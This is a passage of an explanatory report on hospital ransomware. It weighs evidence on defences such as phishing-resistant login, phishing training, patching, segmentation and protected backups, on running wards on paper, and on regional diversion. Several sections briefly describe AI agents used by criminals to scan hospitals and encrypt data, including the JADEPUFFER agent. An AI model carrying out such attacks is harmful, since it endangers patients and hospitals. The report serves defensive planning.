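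A false claim of theft can cost a hospital nearly as much as a true one at first, because somebody has to investigate it. In Ireland, the investigators found no conclusive evidence that data had left the network, even though some of it had appeared online. By August 2022, 15 months after the attack, the HSE had still not told the people affected. An American hospital can't ignore a doubtful claim, because federal guidance tells it to presume a breach when ransomware encrypts patient data, unless it can show that the data were probably not compromised.

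If cheap agents try every known weakness on every hospital, two criminals may find the same way in. The hospital would then have to remove both intruders, and might need two decryption keys to recover a single file. The FBI warned in 2023 that some victims were suffering two ransomware attacks within days of each other. Such double attacks don't require AI, but more attackers would make them more common.

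Agents could help defenders most with gathering information, which took up so much time in Ireland. An agent could read old documentation, draft the missing list of applications, work out which systems depend on one another and write the scripts that restore them. It could also repair a faulty decryption program. Attackers' agents may make investigation easier too. JADEPUFFER's agent explained its aims in comments in its code, which Clark sees as a new opportunity for defenders.

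Several things would limit how much AI agents could help with recovery. The HSE did not collect its security records in one place, and the attack destroyed the server that held its antivirus alerts, so an agent would have had little to read. Technicians may also hesitate to give a language model full control of a network they have only just taken back from an intruder. An agent also cannot replace old hardware or decide which of two conflicting paper notes about a patient is correct.

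If half of a 20-day outage is spent on investigation and the other half on work that can't be sped up, an agent that investigates five times as fast would cut the outage to 12 days (10 ÷ 5 + 10). At $200,000 a day, that would save the hospital $1.6 million. Even an agent that investigated instantly would leave 10 days of downtime. These numbers are invented, and there appears to be no published comparison of hospital recoveries with and without agents.

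The survey data show no clear effect in either direction so far. In the 2026 edition, which covers attacks up to March, Sophos found that the average bill rose by 11% but the average recovery time stayed at three weeks. It also found that attackers got in through software flaws in 18% of attacks, down from 32%, and suggested that using AI to find flaws and better patching had helped. The share could also have fallen because attacks by email increased. Sophos expects attacks through software flaws to increase as AI finds more flaws.

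### When paying no longer works

According to ZeroFox (2026), autonomous agents currently write unreliable code that is likely to lead to broken extortion demands. If agents often encrypt files without keeping the key, both hospitals and criminals will be worse off.

In the earlier example, a key with a 90% chance of working was worth $2.7 million to the hospital without backups. If half of all attackers have lost their keys and the hospital can't tell which, the chance falls to 45% and the key is worth only $1.35 million. Careful gangs then have to accept less because of other criminals' mistakes.

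The hospital is worse off as well. If it could have settled for $1 million, its outage would have averaged 11.5 days (10 days with a working key and 25 without), for a total cost of $3.3 million. If no key exists, the outage lasts 25 days and costs $5 million, and the hospital permanently loses any data it had not backed up. If it pays the $1 million before learning that there is no key, it loses that money too.

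Victims usually ask the attacker to decrypt a few sample files, which would expose an attacker who has no key. But a successful test doesn't prove that every file can be recovered, because an agent may have encrypted some files properly and deleted others.

An unskilled newcomer has much less reason than an established gang to test its software, because the loss of trust when it fails mostly hurts other criminals. Lost keys may still be a temporary problem, as they were for JADEPUFFER's operator.

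Lower payments would not necessarily stop the attacks, because agents also make attacks cheaper. In the earlier example, an attempt costs $500, one in ten succeeds and the affiliate keeps 80% of the ransom. If distrust cut the payment rate from 20% to 10% and the average ransom from $150,000 to $75,000, the affiliate would still earn an average of $600 per attempt, $100 more than it costs. An affiliate who spends $20,000 on each attempt would need far larger ransoms, so they would lose more from the distrust than the careless newcomers who caused it.

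## Which security measures keep attackers out or limit the damage

Recovery costs so much that a hospital would gain a lot from stopping an attack early. But the evidence on how to stop one is weaker than the evidence on deaths or lost revenue. Most of the evidence on defences comes from security companies that study victims. Their data show how attackers got in, but not how often the same defences kept attackers out elsewhere, because organisations that block an attack at the start seldom appear in them.

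### How attackers get in

Phishing messages trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful link. Among the victims in Sophos's 2026 survey, 24% of attacks began with phishing, 26% with other malicious emails, 23% with compromised login details and 18% with a software flaw. Most of the rest began with automated password guessing. Sophos classes 79% of the attacks as identity-based, meaning they used or aimed to steal someone's login. The 79% includes every category except software flaws and downloads, so it apparently includes emails that carried harmful software but never asked for a password.

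Deceiving people was also the most common way in among the cases Coveware handled in the second quarter of 2026, about 14% of which were in health care. Intruders persuaded help desks to reset passwords, for example, or logged in through a supplier's account. In some Silent Ransom Group attacks, people posing as IT staff walked into law offices and talked employees into giving them access to a computer. A hospital would be easier to enter, because strangers walk its corridors all day.

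Coveware also reports that large organisations face more of this targeted deception, while small and medium-sized ones are more likely to be breached through unpatched software or poorly protected remote access. A 25-bed hospital and a national chain may therefore need to fix different weaknesses first.

### Login and help-desk checks

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, often a code from a phone. An attacker can get around it by luring an employee to a fake website and immediately entering the employee's code on the real one. Phishing-resistant methods, such as passkeys and hardware security keys, prevent this because they tie the login to the real website's address and don't give the employee a code that could be stolen.

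HHS's *Hospital Cyber Resiliency Initiative*, a 2023 analysis of US hospitals, reported that more than 90% of those surveyed had adopted multi-factor authentication (MFA). But in Sophos's survey, 97% of the victims whose attack began with compromised login details had MFA in some form.

MFA may still block most attacks on the accounts it covers. If nearly every organisation uses it somewhere, nearly every victim will too. Half of these victims had passkeys in use, which would be hard to explain if passkeys had protected every account. Sophos suspects that many had left gaps, though it adds that attackers are also getting better at bypassing MFA. A hospital would learn more from counting the accounts that still work with only a password, starting with administrators' accounts, than from checking whether it uses MFA at all.

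A strong login does little good if a caller can persuade the help desk to replace it. Coveware recommends treating password resets, account recovery and device registration as security controls. The help desk could, for example, call the employee back on a number it already has. A doctor locked out at night can't wait long for this, so a hospital might let the ward's senior nurse confirm the doctor's identity in person.

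Suppliers need the same checks. Coveware advises giving each supplier's employee a named account with limited rights and an end date. Only 49% of hospitals in the HHS analysis said they covered supply-chain risks adequately. A later study of 69 health care organisations and insurers still found weaknesses in managing these risks, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3rd-party risk, asset management continue to be cybersecurity weak points for healthcare*.

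AI agents make incomplete MFA coverage more dangerous. If one account in 500 lacks MFA, a person who tries 20 stolen passwords will probably miss it, but an agent can try all 500. Working faster does not make a passkey easier to steal. The case for phishing-resistant login is therefore strong in principle, but it is based on how the technology works and how attackers get in, not on a comparison of hospitals with and without it.

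### Phishing training

The best-designed study of any of these measures took place at UC San Diego Health, which received many of Scripps's diverted patients in 2021. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial of 19,789 employees there over eight months in 2023. The hospital divided them into five groups of nearly 4,000 and sent everyone a fake phishing email about once a month. In four groups, employees who clicked the link saw a training page. The page was static or interactive, and gave either general advice or advice about that email. In the control group, employees who clicked saw only an error message.

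About 13.8% of the control group clicked, averaged across ten phishing emails, compared with 12.0% of employees in the trained groups. The difference of 1.7 percentage points is statistically significant but has little practical value. If an attacker sends such an email to 20 employees who decide independently, training lowers the chance that at least one of them clicks from about 95% to 92%.

The wording of the email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. A hospital that sends a hard-to-spot test email in January and an easy one in June could therefore conclude that its training works even if it has no effect. By the end of the trial, 56% had clicked at least once.

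More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users formally completed the material. Those who completed the interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Employees who had taken the compulsory annual course within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue, although this comparison was not randomised.

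The trial measured clicks but not how often staff reported suspicious emails, which training might improve. The hospital also let the test emails past its normal filters, so the click rates overstate how many real phishing emails would succeed. But other studies also cast doubt on training. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 14,000 company employees in which those who received training clicked more often than those who did not. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study at another company, found that rewards did not help and that the exercises could make employees overconfident.

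HHS recommends monthly phishing tests for medium and large health care organisations. On this evidence, hospitals would probably do more good by spending the money on logins that employees can't give away by clicking on a link. The argument is stronger because attackers can use language models to write more persuasive emails, and the vacation email shows how well a good pretext works on trained staff.

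### Patching exposed systems

A patch is a software update that fixes a flaw. WannaCry, the 2017 attack that infected 34 English hospital trusts, is the clearest hospital evidence that patching works. It spread through a Windows flaw that was common in older health care systems, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2019), and Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack. JADEPUFFER's agent also got in through a flaw that had been patched more than a year earlier. Installing the patch would have closed the route in both cases, though the attackers might have found another.

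In the HHS analysis, 89% of hospitals scanned for flaws at least once a quarter. If a hospital scans every 90 days, it notices a newly published flaw after 45 days on average and only then starts the repair. Agents that can try a new flaw on thousands of organisations make this delay much more dangerous.

Hospitals can't patch everything within days, but they can start with the systems that anyone can reach from the internet. In Sophos's survey, 38% of the attacks that began with a flaw, compromised login details or password guessing started in an exposed application or system. Another 21% started in a firewall.

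AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists managing software flaws among the uses of defensive agents. But a hospital usually can't rewrite the software it buys, so it has to wait for the manufacturer's patch and then check that installing it doesn't, for example, cut the link between the laboratory and the patient records. If AI speeds up finding flaws but not patching and testing, the hospital's list of unfinished repairs gets longer.

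The US government's health research agency, ARPA-H, launched a programme called UPGRADE in 2024 to help hospitals repair security flaws within days of their discovery. It funds tools that build a virtual copy of a hospital's equipment, test a repair on the copy and install it with as little interruption as possible. The number of days that working hospitals stay exposed would be a better measure of the programme's success than the number of flaws its tools find.

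### Old medical devices and divided networks

Hospitals can't patch some of their medical devices. A manufacturer may stop supporting an expensive scanner's software many years before the scanner wears out, and replacing it only for security reasons would take money from patient care. The security company Clearwater says that checking an older device for security flaws can also disrupt it while a patient depends on it.

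The usual way to limit how far an intruder can spread is segmentation, which means dividing the network into zones and allowing only the connections each zone needs. An old MRI scanner has to send pictures to an image server, but it doesn't need to reach the payroll system or the internet. With segmentation, an intruder who takes over a receptionist's PC can't connect to the scanner, and one who takes over the scanner can't get much further. Clearwater reports that many hospitals avoid segmentation because it could make devices less useful.

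Medical devices seem to be a smaller danger than their age suggests. Clearwater says they are not yet a prominent target. Across all industries in Sophos's survey, only 3% of the attacks that began with a security flaw, compromised login details or password guessing started in a connected device of any kind. The greater risk is probably an attack spreading from an office computer to medical devices.

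Segmentation should therefore help mainly by limiting lateral movement, which Coveware observed in 76% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026. Intruders mostly moved between systems using the same remote administration tools as IT staff. Software that looks for malicious programs can miss this, but segmentation blocks disallowed connections whatever tool the intruder uses.

Direct evidence from hospitals is limited, mainly to the Guadeloupe director's unconfirmed claim about the hospital's new building. In the attack on British schools, the intruder tried to link the schools' separate account systems, which illustrates a weakness of segmentation. Dividing a network achieves much less if the same administrator password works in every part of it.

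Network segmentation is useful against fast attackers because it works even at night, when nobody is watching. But hospitals tend to add exceptions to the segmentation rules over the years, often for good reasons, and an AI agent can keep testing them until it has tried every one.

### Monitoring and fast isolation

Monitoring software records what happens on each computer and raises an alarm when something looks wrong, such as a receptionist's account searching for backup servers. Staff can then disconnect the computer before the intruder gets further. Coveware saw intruders exploring the network in 52% of its cases, and it recommends treating this exploration as an early warning.

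During the Conti attack on Ireland, Beaumont Hospital and the Department of Health stopped the attack on their own systems by acting on the kind of warning that the HSE misread. These are only two successes, but the comparison is unusually good because all three organisations faced the same attackers in the same week.

Sophos's figures suggest that detecting an attack is of limited use unless someone responds. Attackers encrypted data at 50% of the organisations whose firewall had detected the attack before the ransomware ran, and at 71% of those whose firewall never detected it. This difference may exaggerate the benefit of detection, because Sophos sells firewalls and victims with working firewalls probably had better defences in general.

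Attackers who use agents may leave very little time to respond. One AI-assisted attacker took about three hours to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems. If a hospital's security staff watch for alarms only from nine to five on weekdays, an intruder who starts at a random time and needs three hours has a two in three chance of finishing before anyone looks. An intrusion that takes a week always overlaps with working hours.

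Many organisations can't staff a night shift. Among victims with 100 to 250 employees, 43% told Sophos that they had too few experts monitoring their systems when they were attacked, as did 40% of those with more than 3,000. A small hospital can pay an outside company to monitor its systems overnight, but that company needs permission to disconnect computers without first calling a manager.

Defensive AI agents could respond to attacks faster. Lazer and colleagues describe agents that follow up an alarm by collecting more records and checking related accounts, and that can start containing an attack almost immediately. Their survey covers cybersecurity in general and does not establish how well such agents work in hospitals.

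False alarms would be a particular problem in hospitals. In a hospital with 5,000 computers, an agent that wrongly disconnects each one once in 10,000 days will still disconnect one every other day, or about 180 a year. This is a nuisance in the billing office but could be dangerous if the computer shows patients' heart rhythms. It seems sensible to let an agent isolate office computers by itself but require a person's approval for anything in clinical use.

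Lazer and colleagues also warn that more autonomous systems are harder to predict and audit. Some hospitals may not be ready to supervise them. Censinet's *2026 Healthcare Cybersecurity & AI Benchmarking Study Executive Summary* (2026) reports that the 54 health care organisations it covers are adopting AI faster than they are developing ways to govern it.

### Backups that intruders cannot reach

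A backup helps only if it survives the attack. Hospitals can keep a copy offline, such as on tapes in a locked room, or on storage where nobody can alter or delete it for a fixed period. The accounts that control the backups also have to be separate from the ordinary administrator accounts. Otherwise, an intruder who takes over a senior administrator's account can delete the backups too. Coveware recommends phishing-resistant login for the backup accounts, which is sound advice even though its owner, Veeam, sells backup software.

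Sophos's 2026 survey included 1,214 organisations whose data attackers had encrypted. Of these, 66% used backups to recover, up from 54% the year before. Since 48% reported paying the ransom, at least 14% must have done both, perhaps because their backups were incomplete. These organisations come from every industry, so the rate for hospitals could be quite different.

The evidence on ransom payments applies more directly to hospitals. Health care organisations in Sophos's 2024 survey paid ransoms more than twice as often if attackers had compromised their backups. Organisations that protect their backups well presumably have better security overall, which may explain part of the difference.

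Backups have to be recent and quick to restore. If a hospital has 200 terabytes of records and images and can restore one gigabyte a second, copying the data back takes more than two days, even if nothing goes wrong. A hospital that has never practised a full restoration is likely to discover such delays during an attack.

Offline backups, such as tapes on a shelf, are less vulnerable to AI agents than most other defences, because even a fast and thorough agent can't reach a copy with no connection to the network. However, they don't stop attackers from publishing patients' stolen data, and an old backup may contain the intruder's software as well as the hospital's files.

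### When security slows urgent care

Security measures can also harm patients. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) studied 3,025 US hospitals from 2012 to 2016 and compared changes at those that reported a data breach with changes at the others. In the three years after a breach, patients waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, the test for a suspected heart attack. Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack rose by up to 0.36 percentage points, or 36 more deaths for every 10,000 patients.

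Choi and colleagues attribute this to the security changes that hospitals made afterwards. Longer passwords, extra login steps and computers that lock themselves sooner could delay a nurse. Guidelines call for an ECG within ten minutes of arrival, so 2.7 minutes is a substantial delay. Johnson argues in Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* (2019) that the security changes are a more likely cause than the breach itself, because care kept getting worse for about three years.

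*Do More Patients Die In Hospitals That Experience Data Breaches?* (Low, 2019) reposts a Slate article in which Josephine Wolff points out that the data do not show whether the breached hospitals adopted the security measures blamed for the delays. Johnson acknowledges that the researchers could not determine exactly what caused the change.

The kinds of breach in these years also weaken the explanation. *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* (Lee and Choi, 2021) used the same federal breach list for California, where about two thirds of the breaches were thefts and only 12% involved hacking or other IT incidents. A hospital that loses a laptop will probably encrypt its other laptops, which should not delay an ECG by much. But losing a laptop doesn't disrupt care either, so if care did get worse, something else must have changed.

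A decline in the hospital's management or finances could have led to both careless handling of data and slower care. The study's method controls for differences between hospitals that stay constant over time, but not for such a decline. Lee and Choi found no significant change in hospitals' productivity after a breach. This offers only slight reassurance, because their sample had 31 breaches and a hospital's total output could stay the same while its emergency department became slower.

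The question still matters because urgent care happens every day and attacks are rare. If security changes raised heart attack mortality by 0.36 percentage points, as Choi and colleagues estimate, a hospital that treats 200 heart attacks a year would have about 0.7 extra deaths a year. By the Medicare estimates, an attack on a hospital with 200 Medicare inpatients causes about 2.5 deaths, or 0.1 deaths a year if the yearly risk of an attack is 4%. This comparison leaves out harm to other patients and nearby hospitals, and Choi and colleagues' estimate may well be too high. But even a seventh of their estimated effect would cancel out the lives saved inside the hospital by preventing every attack.

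Hospitals should therefore avoid security measures that slow urgent care, and can do so without losing much protection. Intruders want administrator accounts, remote access and control of the backups. A nurse needs none of these at the bedside, so the strictest checks belong on them. On the wards, a badge that staff tap on a reader can be quicker and safer than a password. Johnson also suggests a "break glass" option for emergencies. This could open a patient's record at once and log who used it for later review, but it shouldn't also give the user an administrator's powers.

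### How strong the evidence is for each measure

The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence about them, not by how well they work. Phishing training comes first because a large trial tested it, even though the trial found little benefit.

| Measure | Best evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing training | Randomised trial of 19,789 hospital employees | Very small benefit |
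| Protected backups | Comparisons of victims with and without usable backups | Victims are much less likely to pay |
| Patching exposed systems | WannaCry and JADEPUFFER, which used flaws with existing patches | Closes known routes, but most attacks start in other ways |
| Monitoring with fast isolation | Two Irish organisations that stopped the Conti attackers | Works if someone acts on the warning in time |
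| Phishing-resistant login and help-desk checks | Data on how attackers got in | Should block common routes if no account is left out |
| Segmentation | Data on lateral movement and one hospital director's account | Should limit the spread, but the benefit is unmeasured |
| Defensive AI agents | General research outside hospitals | Promising but unproven for hospitals |

No trial has directly compared the main measures, and a conventional one would be very hard to run. About 3.6% of US general hospitals suffered a ransomware attack in the six years to 2021. Researchers would need to follow about 2,500 hospitals, more than half of those in the country, for six years to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a measure that halved that rate. In a more practical trial, researchers could hire security testers to attack hospitals with and without a given measure and record how far the testers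 got in a day.

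## How hospitals keep treating patients without computers

No combination of security measures will keep out every intruder, so a hospital also needs a way to treat patients while its computers are down. Outages harm patients when, for example, a nurse can't see an allergy or a surgeon can't get a scan. A printed allergy list or a portable ultrasound machine can sometimes substitute. Such backups help regardless of how the attacker got in or whether it was a person or an AI agent. In the earlier example, an attack on a hospital with 200 Medicare inpatients caused 2.4 extra deaths. If good preparation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save 0.6 lives per attack, but the quarter is a guess because nobody has measured how many deaths preparation prevents.

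Preparing to treat patients without computers also helps when the computers fail for reasons other than an attack. Dutch hospitals closed a department or the whole site 134 times between 2000 and 2020, and IT failures explain much of the rise in closures over that period, according to *A scoping review of internal hospital crises and disasters in the Netherlands*. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 39 Dutch IT outages that disrupted emergency care. About 85% came from errors in the hospitals' own networks and software, and 92% ended within hours. A ransomware outage can last for weeks, so a plan designed for a few hours may not be enough.

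### The first hours

Managers first declare downtime, the signal for staff to stop trying to log in and switch to paper. When an attack hit the University of New Mexico's hospital on 26 October 2026, employees received an alert on their phones to turn off and unplug every desktop computer (Greig, 2026, *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*). The hospital, which has the state's only top-level trauma centre, diverted ambulances for about two hours and began restoring its systems late that afternoon.

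Managers may hesitate to turn patients away while they don't know how much has failed. In a case from *When disasters strike the emergency department*, a hardware fault began to disable systems at a 1,065-bed academic hospital at 10:30 a.m. one day in 2018. At first the hospital closed only its pharmacy. Staff then found that printing, image storage and internal alerts had failed too, and at 4:30 p.m. the hospital stopped accepting emergency patients for five hours. A plan listing which failures require turning emergency patients away might have helped the hospital decide sooner.

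*When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually detailed account of a ransomware attack on a whole hospital. On 13 October 2021, the attack locked the computers at Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, a 546-bed hospital in Hadera, Israel. Staff had no list of the patients on their wards. Managers stopped all procedures except life-saving ones until they were sure the ventilators, intensive care monitors and operating rooms were undamaged.

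A recent read-only copy of the essential records, kept where the attackers couldn't reach it, would have helped. It could be as simple as a list of patients, medicines and allergies that each ward prints twice a day. As a partial substitute, Hillel Yaffe gave its wards laptops with a mobile connection to Israel's national system for sharing patient records.

Another hospital used backup programs during a planned 90-minute shutdown, when it had 1,936 inpatients. According to *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications*, 260 people used one program to look up records. Staff issued 22 prescriptions and test orders through an emergency system, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds each. However, the shutdown began at two in the morning, and staff knew about it in advance.

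### The following weeks on paper

Hillel Yaffe's staff had to improvise a replacement for almost every system.

| What staff lacked | What they did instead |
|---|---|
| Laboratory orders and results | They ran only critical tests, labelled the tubes by hand and carried them to the laboratory. Results came by phone at first and later on paper. |
| Records of patients' blood types | They gave as few transfusions as possible. |
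| Earlier scans and remote viewing | They limited imaging and photographed the scans with smartphones for radiologists. |
| Digital identification of newborns | Two midwives checked each baby and wrote labels for the baby and the mother. |
| Clinic appointment lists | They saw whoever arrived and asked patients to bring their own records. |
| Electronic notes | Within two or three days they had a set of Word forms, which they filed in binders. |

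Senior doctors also took over decisions about who needed a test or a bed, since less experienced doctors tend to order more tests and admit more patients. This is probably one of the easiest ways to reduce the load on a laboratory working by hand.

The evidence on medication errors is mixed. *A review of prescribing & administration errors* (Mehta, Sloss and colleagues, 2019) found 26 medication errors and one unrecorded allergy among 47 patients after a critical care unit at King's College Hospital in London lost its prescribing system without warning. Pharmacists had double-checked the paper charts, but not consistently. *Prescription Errors in a German Psychiatry Institution following a Cyber Attack* (Eberlein, Manaridou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the records of 250 inpatients and found two errors, both minor.

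Critical care patients receive more drugs, and their doses change more often, which probably accounts for much of this gap. The German hospital also required paper prescriptions on only two weekends, and Eberlein and colleagues don't report how many prescriptions they checked. If pharmacists have time to check only some charts, they should start with intensive care. Staff should ask every new patient about allergies, because Straw and colleagues report that an allergy missed at admission is unlikely to be noticed on the ward.

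Hospitals also need to tell patients what to do, such as bring a list of their medicines. In *Something to Talk About*, Kweon, Chung and colleagues (2026) matched Facebook and Reddit posts to 212 ransomware attacks on US health care organisations. Of 144 attacked hospitals with a Facebook page, only 56 used it to keep patients informed. Their posts about an attack stopped after 7.7 days on average, although recovery typically takes 17 to 24 days, according to other research.

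Hillel Yaffe restored its laboratory system in the first week after the attack, patient registration and imaging in the second, electronic records in the fourth, and email after eight weeks. Emergency visits fell from about 2,500 a week to just over 1,500 at the lowest point. The hospital averaged 143 operations a week over the eight weeks, compared with 243 in the same period of 2019. The numbers of births and heart catheterisations did not change significantly, which suggests a hospital can protect some urgent services even in a very severe outage. Abbou and colleagues don't report whether the maternity and heart patients did as well as usual.

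Once the computers work again, staff have to add the paper records to them. Hillel Yaffe's staff put the date, the time and a doctor's signature on each sheet, kept the sheets in a fixed order and later scanned them. Scanning is quick, but the software that warns about drug interactions can't use a handwritten note. It seems sensible to type in allergies, current medicines and blood types before each patient's next treatment, and to scan the rest.

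### Which patients come first

Most of the groups in this table also appear among the patients at risk in the review by Straw and colleagues.

| Patients | Why they need priority | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke | Brain tissue dies by the minute, and doctors need a scan to tell a clot from a bleed. | A scanner that runs without the network, or another stroke centre |
| Heart attack | Heart muscle keeps dying until doctors reopen the artery. | Electrocardiograms on paper, and a catheter laboratory that staff have checked |
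| Intensive care | Patients deteriorate quickly, and computers calculate many of their doses. | Bedside monitors, glucose meters and printed dose tables |
| Cancer treatment | Gaps in radiotherapy let tumours regrow, and some chemotherapy is toxic without close blood monitoring. | Printed treatment plans, and transfer to another centre |
| Transfusion | The wrong blood can kill, but so can waiting during heavy bleeding. | O-negative blood, which almost anyone can receive |
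| Childbirth | A baby in distress may need a caesarean within minutes. | Fetal monitors at the bedside, with a midwife watching them |

Hospitals often keep their instructions for working without computers on the internal network, so each department needs printed copies. Hospitals may also have to decide which patients in a group to treat first. One cancer service in Straw and colleagues' review gave chemotherapy first to patients whose organs were about to fail or whose pain was getting worse.

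Prioritizing patients can mean sending some of them to other hospitals. Community Medical Center in Falls City, Nebraska, diverted critical patients but kept its emergency room open after an attack in October 2026, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026). In Israel, the authorities asked ambulance crews to take people with mild and moderate injuries to other hospitals, which left Hillel Yaffe with the severe ones. Either choice can be right, depending on the hospital. A small hospital may have little to offer a critical patient even on a normal day. Hillel Yaffe is the only hospital in its area and is 50 kilometres from the nearest major centre, so a badly injured patient might not survive the longer journey.

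### How a scanner failure delays trauma care

Willing, Ebbers and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the overload of medical processes due to system failures*, estimated how quickly delays build up when a hospital loses its CT scanner. They built a computer model of the trauma room at Münster University Hospital in Germany, with 26 tasks between the patient's arrival and surgery or intensive care. Each task occupies particular staff and equipment for a set time, so a patient waits if any of them is unavailable. The times came from a register of 3,044 patients treated there between 2009 and 2018.

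The researchers sent 12 simulated patients through the model, two from each of six injury groups. With no disruption, treatment took an average of 69 minutes. A 30-minute scanner outage lengthened treatment by less than 10% (under 7 minutes on the 69-minute average), a 120-minute outage by 47% (about 33 minutes) and a 230-minute outage by up to 128% (up to 89 minutes). Beyond about 50 minutes, each further minute of outage added 0.6% to the treatment time.

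In another scenario, every machine worked but all 12 patients arrived within an hour and a half, as they might after a train crash. Treatment took 159 minutes on average, so losing the scanner for just under four hours was about as disruptive as a mass-casualty incident. With so many patients at once, making the trauma room more efficient helped only up to a point, because everyone still had to wait for the single scanner.

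Slowing the scanner down did much less damage than losing it entirely, and running it at 80% of its normal efficiency caused no notable delay. Many scanners can probably still take images when the network is down, so a hospital could gain a lot by practising using them offline, with a radiologist reading the images on the scanner's own screen.

The model measures time but not deaths, and its patients always wait for the scanner. In practice, a surgeon might operate using an ultrasound, or an ambulance might go to another hospital, so the actual delays could be shorter. They could also be longer, because ransomware usually disables the laboratory and patient records too. The exact percentages are weak evidence about hospitals outside Münster, but the basic pattern is plausible. If technicians can't promise a working scanner within about an hour, the hospital should probably start diverting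 major trauma.

### What downtime drills have shown

The largest drill with detailed published results took place at Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea in July 2024. Bae and colleagues gathered 60 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff in a computer room, where they guided seven simulated outpatients through a virtual copy of the hospital. Each patient got from registration to payment in 25 to 47 minutes. Five facilitators rated the readiness of the emergency prescription program at 90% and that of the virtual hospital software at 70%. The exercise took roughly 80 hours of staff time, not counting preparation.

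This test was fairly easy because none of the simulated patients needed emergency care, the participants sat in the same room, and the scenario assumed that the network and internal messaging still worked, although ransomware may disable both.

A San Diego simulation was much harsher but had only one participant. Marsh-Armstrong, Pacheco and colleagues (2024), in *Design and Pilot Study of a High-Fidelity Medical Simulation*, gave an intensive care doctor four patients and took away the records, laboratory, imaging and phones. One patient was bleeding internally, and the doctor was supposed to find the bleeding with a bedside ultrasound and give O-negative blood. Another patient's heart stopped because of dangerously low potassium, which a laboratory test would normally have shown. The doctor managed all four cases but had already worked through a real ransomware attack.

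Staff may also fail to notice that something is wrong. In *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*, nurses in Germany worked a simulated night shift with actors as patients. Bae and colleagues report that the monitors showed manipulated readings and that only about 60% of the 20 nurses recognised the problem. This is only indirect evidence, because ransomware rarely falsifies readings. But it suggests that nurses need practice checking monitor readings against the patient's condition.

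No study appears to have shown that drills reduce deaths during attacks, and there may not be one for a long time. The Medicare study's estimates, based on 74 attacks, are so imprecise that researchers would need roughly 1,000 attacks, half of them on hospitals that had held drills, for an 80% chance of detecting that drills halved the extra deaths. A more realistic trial would hold surprise drills at trained and untrained hospitals and compare medication errors or how long urgent blood results take.

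The case for drilling staff in paper procedures rests mainly on common sense and low cost. Straw and colleagues report that younger doctors, who trained entirely on digital systems, struggle most with the change to paper. As older staff retire, fewer people will remember how to run a ward without computers.

### Help from neighbouring hospitals

Neighbouring hospitals can prepare for diverted patients only if they know that patients are coming. One worker at a neighbouring hospital wrote on Reddit that a shift had begun with 65 patients held in the emergency department. Attacked hospitals are often slow to say publicly what happened, partly for legal reasons. Kweon and colleagues found that 41% of first Facebook posts described the attack only as a system outage. But neighbouring hospitals only need to know which services have stopped and for how long, and a manager can tell them that by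 phone without admitting to a cyberattack.

Somebody also has to divide the ambulances among hospitals, or the nearest one will receive most of them. At the time of the Scripps attack, San Diego hospitals normally had to review a diversion every two hours, but not if they had declared an internal disaster, according to Dameff and colleagues. They argue that regions should plan for ransomware as they do for other disasters. Cheshire Medical Center, Monadnock's neighbour, asked crews to take only noncritical patients elsewhere, EMS1 reports. This sensibly leaves room at the nearest working hospital for patients who can't safely travel further.

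Neighbouring hospitals can lend staff and equipment as well as take patients. They could run blood tests, sterilise surgical instruments or send nurses. Hospitals can agree on who pays and whether a visiting nurse may give drugs much more easily before an attack than during one.

### When several hospitals lose their computers at once

Hospitals can divert patients only if other hospitals can take them. If a share d of a region's capacity stops working and the other hospitals take all the displaced patients, their load rises by d / (1 − d). If the attacked hospitals can still treat a share k of their usual patients, the load on the other hospitals rises by d × (1 − k) / (1 − d). The last column of the table sets k at 60%. Hillel Yaffe had about that share of its usual emergency visits in its worst week.

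| Share of the region's capacity under attack | Extra load elsewhere if attacked hospitals close | Extra load if they still treat 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 33% | 13% |
| Half | 100% | 40% |
| Three quarters | 300% | 120% |

A hospital that is usually 85% full can't take 40% more patients for long, let alone twice as many. Treating patients well using paper instead of computers therefore matters most when several hospitals are in trouble, because every patient an attacked hospital can still treat is one fewer for its neighbours to take.

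Failures that affect several hospitals at once are fairly common. Of the 65 disruptive attacks in the Health Management Academy's count, 21 hit two or more hospitals, and 44% of the Dutch IT outages that Bae and colleagues cite affected several sites at once. Sharing services can also spread a failure. *What are the implications for patient safety and experience* reports that two large English teaching hospitals lost electronic laboratory results for three weeks in 2016 because one was running tests for the other. AI agents could add to the risk by letting one criminal attack several hospitals in the same week.

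*A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Optimizing the Resilience of Hospital Networks to Cyberattacks* (Helfrich and Grass, 2026) models 62 hospitals in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. In the model, a planner spends a limited budget on preparation, an attacker chooses the most damaging attack, and the hospitals then reschedule treatment as well as they can. The planner can buy agreements to share patients and staff, spare capacity such as stored equipment and temporary workers, or better computer security. Even with the best plan, the modelled hospitals needed 76 days to clear the backlog after a two-week outage.

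A smaller version with four hospitals compared the kinds of preparation. The loss score mainly counts delayed and missed procedures.

| Preparation | Loss score, compared with none | Days to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 102 |
| Sharing agreements | 93% | 81 |
| Better computer security | 86% | 102 |
| Spare capacity | 39% | 81 |
| Sharing agreements and spare capacity | 37% | 54 |
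| All three | 15% | 46 |

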